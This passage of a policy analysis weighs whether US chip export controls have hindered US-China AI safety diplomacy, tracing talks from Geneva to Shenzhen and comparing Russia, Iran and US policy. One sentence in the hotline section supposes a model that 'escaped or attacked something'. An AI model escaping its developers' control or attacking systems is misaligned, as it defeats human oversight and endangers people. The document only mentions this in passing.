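| October 17, 2023: wider chip controls | November 1: China signs the Bletchley Declaration. November 15: Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks | 2 to 4 weeks |
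| Early May 2024: some licenses to supply Huawei revoked | May 14: official AI talks in Geneva | 1 week |
| November 11, 2024: TSMC stops supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, on American orders | November 16: Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | 5 days |
| January 2025: diffusion rule | February 2025: China signs the Paris AI summit's declaration, which the United States does not | 4 weeks |
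| April 2025: Nvidia's H20 blocked, until July | May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to an official AI dialogue | 13 months |
| November 16, 2026: remote-access rule | November 19: Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | 3 days |

Most of the gaps are short, but the United States acted so often that almost any meeting would have come soon after some new measure. A more telling comparison is with the times China has cut off talks to punish the United States. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of talks and cooperation, including those on climate change. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

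Beijing has responded to chip controls differently, by restricting exports of materials. For example, the day after the United States imposed new controls in December 2024, Beijing banned exports to it of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It did not use the AI talks to retaliate. So Beijing is capable of breaking off security talks in anger, but technology denial doesn't seem to make it do so.

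This still leaves open whether there would have been more talks, or better ones, without the controls.

### What each side raised in Geneva

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither government announced a joint result. On the same day, President Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

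The meeting lasted only a few hours, so the time Chinese diplomats spent on chips crowded out some discussion of dangerous models. But the Americans also raised Chinese surveillance and hacking, and they would probably have done so even if the United States had been selling China every chip it wanted.

The two governments spoke that August of holding a second round, but none took place before Biden left office. He and Xi reached the agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima in November. In May, Washington had publicly urged China to make this commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made. China therefore accepted a limit on military AI while the controls were in force, and five days after a new control took effect. Beijing gave up almost nothing by agreeing, since no government is known to want a machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the agreement had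 no means of verification.

### A lull, then three summits

After Lima, the two governments held no official AI talks for more than a year and a half. New controls came at the start of this lull, which fits the backfire claim, but a new American president also took office around then. Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that spring each country raised its tariffs on the other above 100 percent. There is little sign that Washington asked for safety talks in these months and Beijing refused.

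The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. Washington had eased its treatment of chip licenses four months earlier, but this reduction in denial can't explain much of China's return to the talks, because two other causes were close in time. The two countries had reached a trade truce in the autumn of 2025. A more immediate cause appeared in April, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model raised concern about AI risk at high levels in both countries, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

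The first session took place in New York in September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles China's trade with Washington, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻. It was the first AI dialogue of any kind under the Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted beforehand.

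Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced the same two measures but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promised the next exchange "by November", where the Chinese text had "in November". CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

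### The week of the remote-access rule

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use that month's talks to compare methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for serious AI incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relations, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, Phoenix TV's website, 2026).

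Six days later the US Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule. The timing was very bad for the talks. If technology denial makes Beijing stop engaging on safety, that week was a natural time for it to do so.

Two Chinese ministries replied the next day. The foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to understandings between the two governments (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but it also asked the United States to return to "resolving differences through consultation and cooperation" (English version in Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry threatened to suspend the AI dialogue.

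Xi then welcomed Trump at the airport, something he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They met for an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. At the wider summit, Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle AI.

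The status of the practical plans is less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on November 17 the dialogue's next round was still pending, and neither government had explained who would staff the incident line or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to the same outlet's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents talked about AI, but there is no good public evidence that their experts compared testing methods or that anyone can use the line yet.

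A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, and Beijing declined. Communication could be even harder after an AI incident, because the company whose model escaped or attacked something might not tell its own government for days, and that government might not want to tell a rival that the model existed.

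The week is also a limited test of the backfire claim. Xi was hosting leaders from around the Pacific and would have embarrassed himself by quarreling with the most powerful of them. The trade truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027, and the two countries were still negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, so Beijing had plenty to lose besides the AI talks. Because the rule has a 90-day grace period, many Chinese developers will not feel its effects until mid-February. If Beijing continues the dialogue after its companies lose their rented chips, and with no summit approaching, that would be much stronger evidence against the claim than the events in Shenzhen.

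### What the leaders agreed on military AI

The main reported result from Shenzhen is an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement to CNBC on November 20, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It would go well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

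How far this goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons depends on which of Bessent's sentences one takes literally. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target, but then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would not. Armies on both sides are developing autonomous weapons, so the first version would seriously constrain them, while the second would change little. Bessent was also giving one side's account of a private conversation. In 2024 both governments included the nuclear statement in their published accounts of the meeting, which is better evidence that they had agreed on the same thing.

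China's earlier record on military AI doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about technology denial. China endorsed the call at the Hague summit four months after the first chip controls. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, it declined to endorse a more detailed document, which the United States endorsed. Rising hostility could explain the change, but so could the text, since vague principles are easier to accept than specific ones. Neither country signed the declaration from the third summit, in February 2026.

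In the same interview, Bessent defended the chip restrictions and said approvingly that remote access had been curtailed. He said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". At least in public, the American side also treats technology denial and safety talks as separate.

### Four ways to read the record

The simplest reading is that technology denial does not block talks. The timeline supports this, as does Beijing's habit of retaliating with restrictions on metal exports. But the two countries that build nearly all the most powerful AI have met only a handful of times in four years, and the controls could have contributed to that poor record without stopping any particular meeting. The Geneva meeting suggests they may have done so by giving diplomats something else to argue about.

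Another possibility is that the talks survive because they impose so little on either side. Nothing the two governments have announced requires a developer to test a model, delay a release or open a data center to inspectors. Both governments can gain from looking responsible, and their leaders need something to announce at a summit. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but each also values AI as a means of competing, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

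Talks have some value to governments, which would otherwise not bother to suspend them in protest. They also carry some risk, because a frank discussion of model testing could reveal how capable a country's models are. But they demand little of governments, which helps explain why meetings continue through new controls, why they have led to so little, and why the White House could approve of a dialogue while rejecting regulation.

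A third reading is that a lagging state wants rules that would bind the leader. The contrast between the two presidents fits this reading well. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same division in Shenzhen. On the public record of 2026, China has asked for international rules even though it is the target of technology denial, and the United States, which is denying the technology, has resisted them.

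But Xi can call for global rules at no risk as long as Trump is certain to reject them. China has declined more concrete proposals, such as the Seoul document on military AI and Amodei's proposed slowdown. The rules Beijing supports also cover access as well as safety. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked for human control and risk testing, but it also demanded that countries stop using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. A lagging state might well want the access provisions more than the safety ones.

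The last reading is that Beijing takes part in safety talks to get relief from the controls. The choice of negotiators supports this, because He Lifeng's job is trade, and officials who negotiate tariffs are not an obvious choice for comparing tests of dangerous models. After the May summit, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that an AI dialogue run by the trade teams would lean toward trade issues, with export controls and the governance of models as its practical agenda. It also gave a more innocent explanation for using the trade teams, which was that they already met often and had a channel that worked.

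There is no sign that Beijing responded to the November rule by demanding relief from the controls as a condition for continuing the talks, as it should have if relief were its main purpose. China has also been slow to use the relief it already has. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under license, because China is trying to build its own. He has a political reason to play down Chinese demand, but his account is believable because self-reliance has long been Chinese policy. Beijing probably wants the controls to end, for both computing power and status, without wanting its companies to depend on American chips again.

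These readings are compatible. The talks probably survive because they require little, and the hope of relief may help explain who attends them. The record does rule out the strong form of the fourth premise, in which denial makes the target state stop talking. A weaker form, in which denial keeps the talks shallow, is still plausible. But American policy would have been enough to keep them shallow in 2025 and 2026, whatever Beijing wanted.

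### Safety as a cover for containment

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that Americans talk about AI safety to hold China back. The hostile Chinese reactions to Amodei's slowdown essay were typical.

The suspicion extends to the talks themselves. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said two months before the September summit that the Trump administration had asked for an AI dialogue because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further, and that this would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Washington soon did tighten them with the remote-access rule, which would have made it harder for any commentators who had expected good faith to defend that view.

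Some people who want cooperation make a milder version of this argument. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who takes part in unofficial AI dialogues, said at the Paris summit in 2025 that worsening US-China relations were hurting joint efforts to manage AI risks. That July, Premier Li Qiang warned an AI conference in Shanghai that technological monopolies and restrictions could make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in the same speech.

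Some of the suspicion is reasonable. A rule that freezes AI at its current level would preserve the American lead, whether or not anyone intended it to. American officials have also said things that would reinforce it. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience in July 2026 that the United States should keep talking because talks show where Chinese AI is going. If Washington were shut out of them, she said, it would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This is a sensible argument to make to Americans who distrust dialogue, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to keep quiet about safety failures.

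The controls' effect on this suspicion is hard to prove because the suspicion has older sources. Chinese diplomats argued long before 2022 that rich countries used climate and nonproliferation rules to keep others down, and many developing countries to which the United States has never denied chips say the same. Still, the controls are the best evidence for the suspicion. Xi announced his governance initiative the day after the United States tightened them in October 2023. He could not have written it overnight, so it was hardly a response to that round, but its clauses on coercion and supply chains make little sense unless the drafters were thinking of controls in general.

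One piece of evidence suggests the suspicion is mainly about who proposes a limit and what comes with it. Leading Chinese scientists have signed statements about catastrophic AI risk that are stronger than anything in Amodei's essay. Those statements came from a joint group of scientists and did not ask anyone to stop selling chips to China. Scientists differ from officials, and those who sign already worry about the risk. But their signatures would be hard to explain if Chinese elites regarded the whole idea of AI catastrophe as an American trick. An American official who wants a serious answer to a safety proposal would be wise to send it without a chip control attached.

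### How scientists and companies kept talking

The best-known unofficial channel, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in October 2023, a year after the first chip controls, when Chinese and Western scientists met in England. The group had met four times by July 2025, twice in China. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, an AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction.

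The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing also continued a dialogue on AI and national security that they began in 2019. Its participants discussed limits on AI around nuclear weapons well before the presidents did so in Lima. The usual argument for such meetings is that people without authority can work out language that officials later adopt. Outsiders cannot tell how much the dialogue influenced the Lima sentence, since American and European officials were making the same proposal.

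Unofficial contact of this kind is a weak measure of a state's receptiveness because participants choose to attend and cannot commit their governments to anything. But China could stop its scientists from taking part, so their attendance means that Beijing tolerates the discussion and probably finds it useful.

Companies have found it harder to maintain contact. In 2023 staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. Since then OpenAI has blocked its services in China, Anthropic has extended its own ban to companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership, and American developers have accused Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the September 2026 state dinner for Xi in Washington, but a dinner offers little opportunity to compare safety tests. Much of this distance comes from commercial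 rivalry and the companies' own decisions, which no export control required.

Technology denial can also limit expert contact directly, whether or not it offends Beijing. Under American law, telling a foreigner how a controlled technology works can count as an export. Published research is exempt, so scientists can discuss papers freely, but an engineer at an AI company might hesitate to explain an unpublished safety method to a Chinese colleague. Washington's choice of partners has also limited contact. The international network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in November 2024 did not include China.

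### What chips could buy

If Beijing wants relief from the controls and Washington wants safer Chinese AI, the two governments might be able to trade chips for safety commitments. Nuclear diplomacy has exchanged access to technology for restraint in this way. In AI, the disagreement is partly over whether Beijing values relief from the controls enough to make commitments in return, and partly over whether Washington should offer it.

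Washington has shown that its export controls are negotiable. It let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in July 2025 after trade talks with China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chip as a bargaining tool. Later that year, the United States suspended a rule that had extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies, while China suspended new limits on rare earths. Washington then allowed sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds. In each case it got minerals, money or calmer relations, but no known commitment about dangerous models. Washington evidently ranked safety below those aims, so it is hard to blame Beijing alone for the lack of a safety deal.

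*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations overestimated the leverage they could gain by withholding chips or trading them. Smuggling weakens the controls, and developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to do more with less hardware. The article says little about safety commitments, but its argument implies that if chips matter less each year, offering them in exchange for such commitments will also become less effective, and the best time for a deal may already have passed. The few orders for the H200 also suggest that the offer has become less attractive.

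The argument probably goes too far, though. China's commerce ministry would hardly have threatened countermeasures over rented chips if Chinese developers could easily do without them, and American developers are still spending enormous sums on hardware. Efficient methods also help developers who already have many chips. Chatham House itself recommends that the United States and its allies add further controls over large training runs, access to finished models and use of the cloud. Those controls would give them more to bargain with but, if the backfire account is right, would also give China more grievances.

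RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) proposes a way for the United States to keep its technology controls and still talk with China. RAND's main concern is that safety technology can also make AI more capable. For example, a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could help a developer train it to do so. Developers can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly, to promote Communist Party doctrine as easily as honesty. RAND therefore favors subjects that reveal little about engineering, such as how companies manage risk, which capabilities should cause alarm and how to report incidents. China's AI regulations already required incident reports, so Americans might also learn from the talks.

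Of the two items Bessent planned for November, an incident line is on RAND's list of safer subjects. By RAND's advice, comparing methods for testing models is riskier, unless the experts discuss only when a model should be tested and by whom, and leave out the tests themselves. RAND also stresses that early contact makes later cooperation easier. During the Cold War, the United States shared ideas about electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, whose experts it knew. It found this much harder with China and Pakistan, where it lacked such contacts.

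Defenders of the controls also object that in any trade, a promise to test models could lapse the day after the chips arrive, while the chips would go on working for years. Offering chips in return for caution could also give a government a reason to look careless first. The offer itself can cause anger, as the Iranian experiment on sacred values showed.

A bargain could meet the first of these objections by offering access that Washington can take back. Instead of shipping chips to China, the United States could license data centers abroad to serve a Chinese developer for a year at a time, and renew the license only if the developer's latest model had passed agreed tests. Beijing would have to accept that Washington could cut off the computing power, which its self-reliance policy is meant to prevent. Washington would need a way to confirm the test results without learning or revealing how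 the model works. The remote-access rule already creates the necessary licenses but currently attaches no safety conditions to them, so being careful doesn't give a Chinese developer a stronger claim to one.

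## Russia, Iran, the United States and its allies compared

China's record alone is not enough to establish the effect of technology denial, because no one can observe how China would behave if it could buy any chip it wanted. Other countries provide some of the missing evidence. Russia and Iran have lost access to more technology than China has, the United States has lost access to almost none, and its allies lost access to two AI models for a few weeks in June 2026. If denial is necessary for race framing and weak safety restraint, neither should appear in countries that have been denied nothing. If it is sufficient, both should appear wherever denial is severe.

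Denial could also matter without being necessary or sufficient. Smoking is neither for lung cancer, but it still causes many cases.

### Russia lost more than chips

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States started requiring licenses for nearly all chips and computers bound for Russia and adopted a policy of refusing them. It also extended the controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar measures. TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers. Nvidia suspended sales to Russia in March and left the country in October.

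Western governments restricted exports to Russia, including AI chips and aircraft parts, to weaken its army and punish the invasion of Ukraine. Many companies also left by choice. Russia's case therefore combines technology denial with general sanctions, corporate boycotts and a war, any of which could have changed how its leaders talk about AI.

Russia's revised national AI strategy of February 2024 shows how little computing power the country has. It listed a shortage of compute and restrictions by "unfriendly" states among Russia's problems. It also set a 2030 target of at least 1 exaflop (a billion billion operations per second) for all Russian supercomputers combined, up from 0.073 in 2022. Depending on the numerical precision, the target equals somewhere between 1,000 and 30,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia alone probably has more than twice the upper figure.

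### What Russian leaders said before the sanctions

Russia already treated AI as a race, sought self-reliance and favored light regulation before the chip sanctions. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017, more than four years before the sanctions, that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. Russia's first AI strategy, from 2019, listed "technological sovereignty" among its principles and called for using mainly domestic AI. A government policy paper of 2020 recommended light regulation to encourage the industry.

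Russia faced some technology denial in those years. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU restricted exports with military uses. But Russian companies could still buy advanced chips, and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, built a supercomputer from Nvidia hardware in 2019. These restrictions may have encouraged talk of sovereignty, but they are very unlikely to have created the idea that AI will determine who rules the world.

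The sanctions gave Russian leaders a concrete example of dependence. At a Moscow AI conference on November 26, 2026, Putin said the country must never be in a position where someone abroad "presses a button" and everything stops working. Russia's partners had at one point simply left, he said, and businesses had struggled as a result (Kommersant, 2026). He also feared that foreigners might secretly use a program for their own ends, and that a model trained on foreign values would pass them on to millions of people without their noticing. The departure of foreign companies explains his fear of being cut off, but the fear about values fits a government that controls the media, and would probably exist even if Nvidia had stayed.

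In the same speech, Putin argued against trying to stop technological progress with bans, according to the state-funded outlet Life.ru (2026). Izvestia (2026) reported that he also proposed updating the national strategy to run until 2036. Reports differ on whether he still sees AI as a race for world power. The business outlet RBC (2026) wrote that he had revised his famous remark and now thought that even the newest models did not guarantee superiority, because it also requires people and autonomous systems working together. Infox (2026), a smaller news site, reported that he repeated the remark and added that he had said it ten years ago.

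If RBC is right, race framing in Russia softened after more than four years of severe denial. One explanation, from the race models, is that a follower too far behind to win has little reason to take risks. Another is that a political leader whose country has no frontier model has an obvious motive to play down the importance of such models.

### The Russian AI law of 2026

In June 2026 the Russian government redrafted the bill for the country's first general AI law, moving from tough regulation of the industry to stimulating it, according to the state broadcaster RT (2026). The head of Digital Economy, an industry association, welcomed the bill's focus on large models because it spared small developers excessive regulation. This is an ordinary business argument that can be explained without sanctions, and Chinese companies made similar ones about the 2023 generative AI rule.

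The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on July 8, and Putin signed it on July 26. According to the state agency Sputnik (2026), the law covers "large foundation models", which it defines as programs with at least a billion parameters that can match or exceed people at intellectual tasks and serve as a base for other software. The size threshold is very low. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 2,800 times the threshold.

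Russia's AI law creates two privileged categories of model, "sovereign" and "national". A model is sovereign only if a Russian company develops it, controls it throughout its life and runs it in Russian data centers, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). A national model must also have a Russian developer but may include foreign open-source components. The government can require its own information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only sovereign or national models. Both kinds must obey Russian law and respect "traditional spiritual and moral values", and Sputnik adds that they must pass a check to confirm that they do.

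Sanctions probably shaped this part of the law a good deal, since its stated aims include technological independence, as the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported. The national category accommodates some Russian companies' existing use of Chinese open weights. If the law had accepted only domestic components, the government would have had fewer and weaker models. Western denial has therefore made Russia more dependent on China's release policy, which Moscow doesn't control either.

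The law's effect on safety restraint is harder to judge. Its main duties concern who owns a model, where it runs and what values its output reflects. Developers must also label audio and images made with large models, which is a product rule. They may train on publicly available material without infringing copyright, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Most provisions on models take effect in March 2027, and existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia.

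The State Duma (2026) describes the law as a framework that the government must fill in with further rules, and its chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, promised to return to the main provisions before the end of the year. The government's rules could still include tests of whether models help with weapons or hacking. Putin said in November that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behavior of its foundation models, according to RT. But the Russian word for safety, *bezopasnost*, also means security, as does the Chinese *anquan*. Putin more likely meant security, because his speech was about foreign buttons and foreign values.

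Russia's AI rules would probably have been light and political even without the sanctions, but technology denial added the demand that models be Russian.

### A refusal that came before the chip sanctions

Military AI offers the best before-and-after comparison because Russia has stated its position on autonomous weapons for years in the same UN talks, which began in Geneva in 2014. Well before 2022, Russia argued there that existing humanitarian law was enough and that a treaty would be premature. The United States and Israel also opposed negotiating a treaty.

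Russia has voted consistently with that position. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia, Belarus, India and Mali against. The United States voted in favor. India's vote shows that a government can resist limits on these weapons without being the target of a chip embargo. Iran, which has been under sanctions far longer than Russia, abstained, as did China and Israel.

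The manner of Russia's participation changed in 2022. That March it prevented the Geneva group from opening formally, complaining that Western restrictions kept its experts from traveling, and the delegates met informally instead. Because of the war, organizers also left Russia out of the military AI summits in The Hague and Seoul and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. In late 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a UN committee resolution on military AI that grew out of the Hague and Seoul summits.

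Sanctions and isolation thus seem to have reduced Russia's engagement but not its willingness to accept limits, which was already very low. Other governments caused the isolation as much as Moscow did. When Russia is not invited to a safety summit, its absence doesn't show whether it would have signed the declaration. Russia still works with governments that invite it, and in July 2025 it joined the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in a statement calling for UN-centered AI governance.

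### Iran under decades of denial

The United States first sanctioned Iran in 1979 and imposed a nearly complete trade embargo in 1995, so Iran never had normal access to AI technology to lose. Nvidia cannot legally sell it AI chips, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their models there. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, restricted Iranian accounts in 2019 and restored them in 2021 after getting a US license. In September 2022, the US government widened a sanctions exemption for cloud services to help Iranian protesters communicate. Many providers still stayed away, because violating sanctions by mistake can cost far more than Iranian customers would bring in.

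Iranian researchers have some smuggled hardware and whatever open-weight models they can download. Simorgh, a supercomputer that Amirkabir University in Tehran presented in 2021, performs 0.56 quadrillion operations per second, which fewer than 20 Nvidia H100 chips could match.

In 2024 Iran's Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which sets policy on education and culture, approved a national AI document that aims to make the country one of the world's top ten in AI within a decade. The government created a National AI Organization that year, but President Masoud Pezeshkian's new administration soon downgraded it, and in 2025 parliament moved to restore it. In March 2025 officials showed a prototype of a national AI platform that they said would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet.

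Where these plans discuss safety, they mostly cover Islamic ethics, privacy, culture and dependence on foreigners. Iran has no binding rules on frontier risks, but this is weak evidence about the effect of denial. Iran has no frontier models to regulate, and most countries at its income level have no such rules either, including many that face no restrictions on buying chips.

War and poverty explain much of the rest. Power shortages have repeatedly closed Iranian offices and factories, inflation has lowered real salaries, and many of the best engineers have emigrated. During the war of June 2025, Israel killed Iranian scientists and the Iranian government cut most of the country off from the internet. Sanctions contributed to the poverty, so their effects on AI policy are partly indirect. But even if Washington had exempted all AI chips from the embargo, Iran would probably still lack both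 an advanced AI program and the officials to inspect one.

Iran's case is more informative about attitudes toward international limits. In August 2024, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei told Pezeshkian's cabinet that foreign powers would one day set up an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs. He warned that Iran would need the new agency's permission to enter the deeper layers of the technology unless it had mastered them by then.

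Khamenei's speech is among the clearest examples of technology denial making a leader less receptive to safety restraint. Western supporters of AI safety often propose an "IAEA for AI" as a model of fairness and technical competence. Khamenei treated the prospect of such an agency as a reason to hurry, so that Iran could advance before anyone restricted it. His suspicion came from the nuclear dispute rather than chip controls. This suggests that a history of denial in one technology can make a country distrust proposals about another, and that easing chip controls would do little to remove the suspicion. However, this is a single speech, and the following year Iran joined other BRICS members in supporting AI governance through the UN.

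### A race without denial

Nobody keeps American AI developers from getting compute, although China's limits on rare earth exports hurt some American manufacturers. Yet race framing is at least as strong in the United States as in China, which suggests that it does not require technology denial.

American politicians have also cited the AI race as a reason to oppose AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order said the country was in a race with adversaries and that companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination,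 according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He defines it as the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and so become secure. He finds it in companies as well as governments. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

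Abiri does not dispute that there is a race. He asks what would have to be true for deregulation to help a country win it, and arrives at three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer than being slightly slower with them.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Against the second, he cites environmental law, where well-designed rules have often encouraged better technology. Against the third, he argues that deregulation exposes a country to AI-assisted hacking and disinformation in the near term, bioweapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. If every country reasons this way, each removes its own safeguards and all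 become less safe, which is what the title refers to.

The argument about lasting leads is weaker than it looks. The 9 and 2 percent figures come from scores based on which chatbot answers users prefer, and these scores can be nearly equal even when one model is much better at hard tasks. The American lead has been short but persistent, at roughly seven months. The environmental analogy is also loose, because a rule requiring developers to wait for test results delays them in a way that a cleaner engine does not. These objections do not affect Abiri's third point, because a country's own unsafe model can harm it regardless of who is ahead.

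Causation may even run from race framing to denial, since Washington justified its chip controls partly by the need to stay ahead.

The US military faces no technology denial and is the best supplied in the world, but its policy also shows weak safety restraint. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from military workflows, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The move penalized the company for refusing to drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

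But some American states have stronger rules than the federal government. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, notes that there is no comprehensive federal AI law, but California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. China has no binding equivalent. Federalism explains this difference better than technology denial does, because a state governor can regulate while the president campaigns against regulation.

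### Testing models in the middle of a race

The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 is the main evidence that framing AI as a race does not always prevent safety measures. Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary, calls it a notable departure for an administration that revoked Joe Biden's AI order on its first day. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

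The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, runs classified benchmarks under the order, and its director decides which models count as "covered". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer can then ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give officials access for up to 30 days, and help choose which trusted partners get the model early. Officials get their access before those partners do, so they can see the model before almost any outsider.

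All of this is voluntary. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. The final order rules out mandatory licensing and has no specific provisions on safety testing. It is also narrower than existing testing. Under agreements that began in the Biden years, CAISI examines models for biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

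The order is therefore a modest step, but it came after Anthropic's Mythos showed what a model could do to software. Competition with China had not eased, and the administration's general view of regulation had not changed. Mythos had alarmed Chinese officials too, so the same capability moved the United States and China in similar directions within months. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology denial is the main influence on how each country responds to danger.

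### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, ten days after the testing order, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that citizens of allied countries got no exception. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

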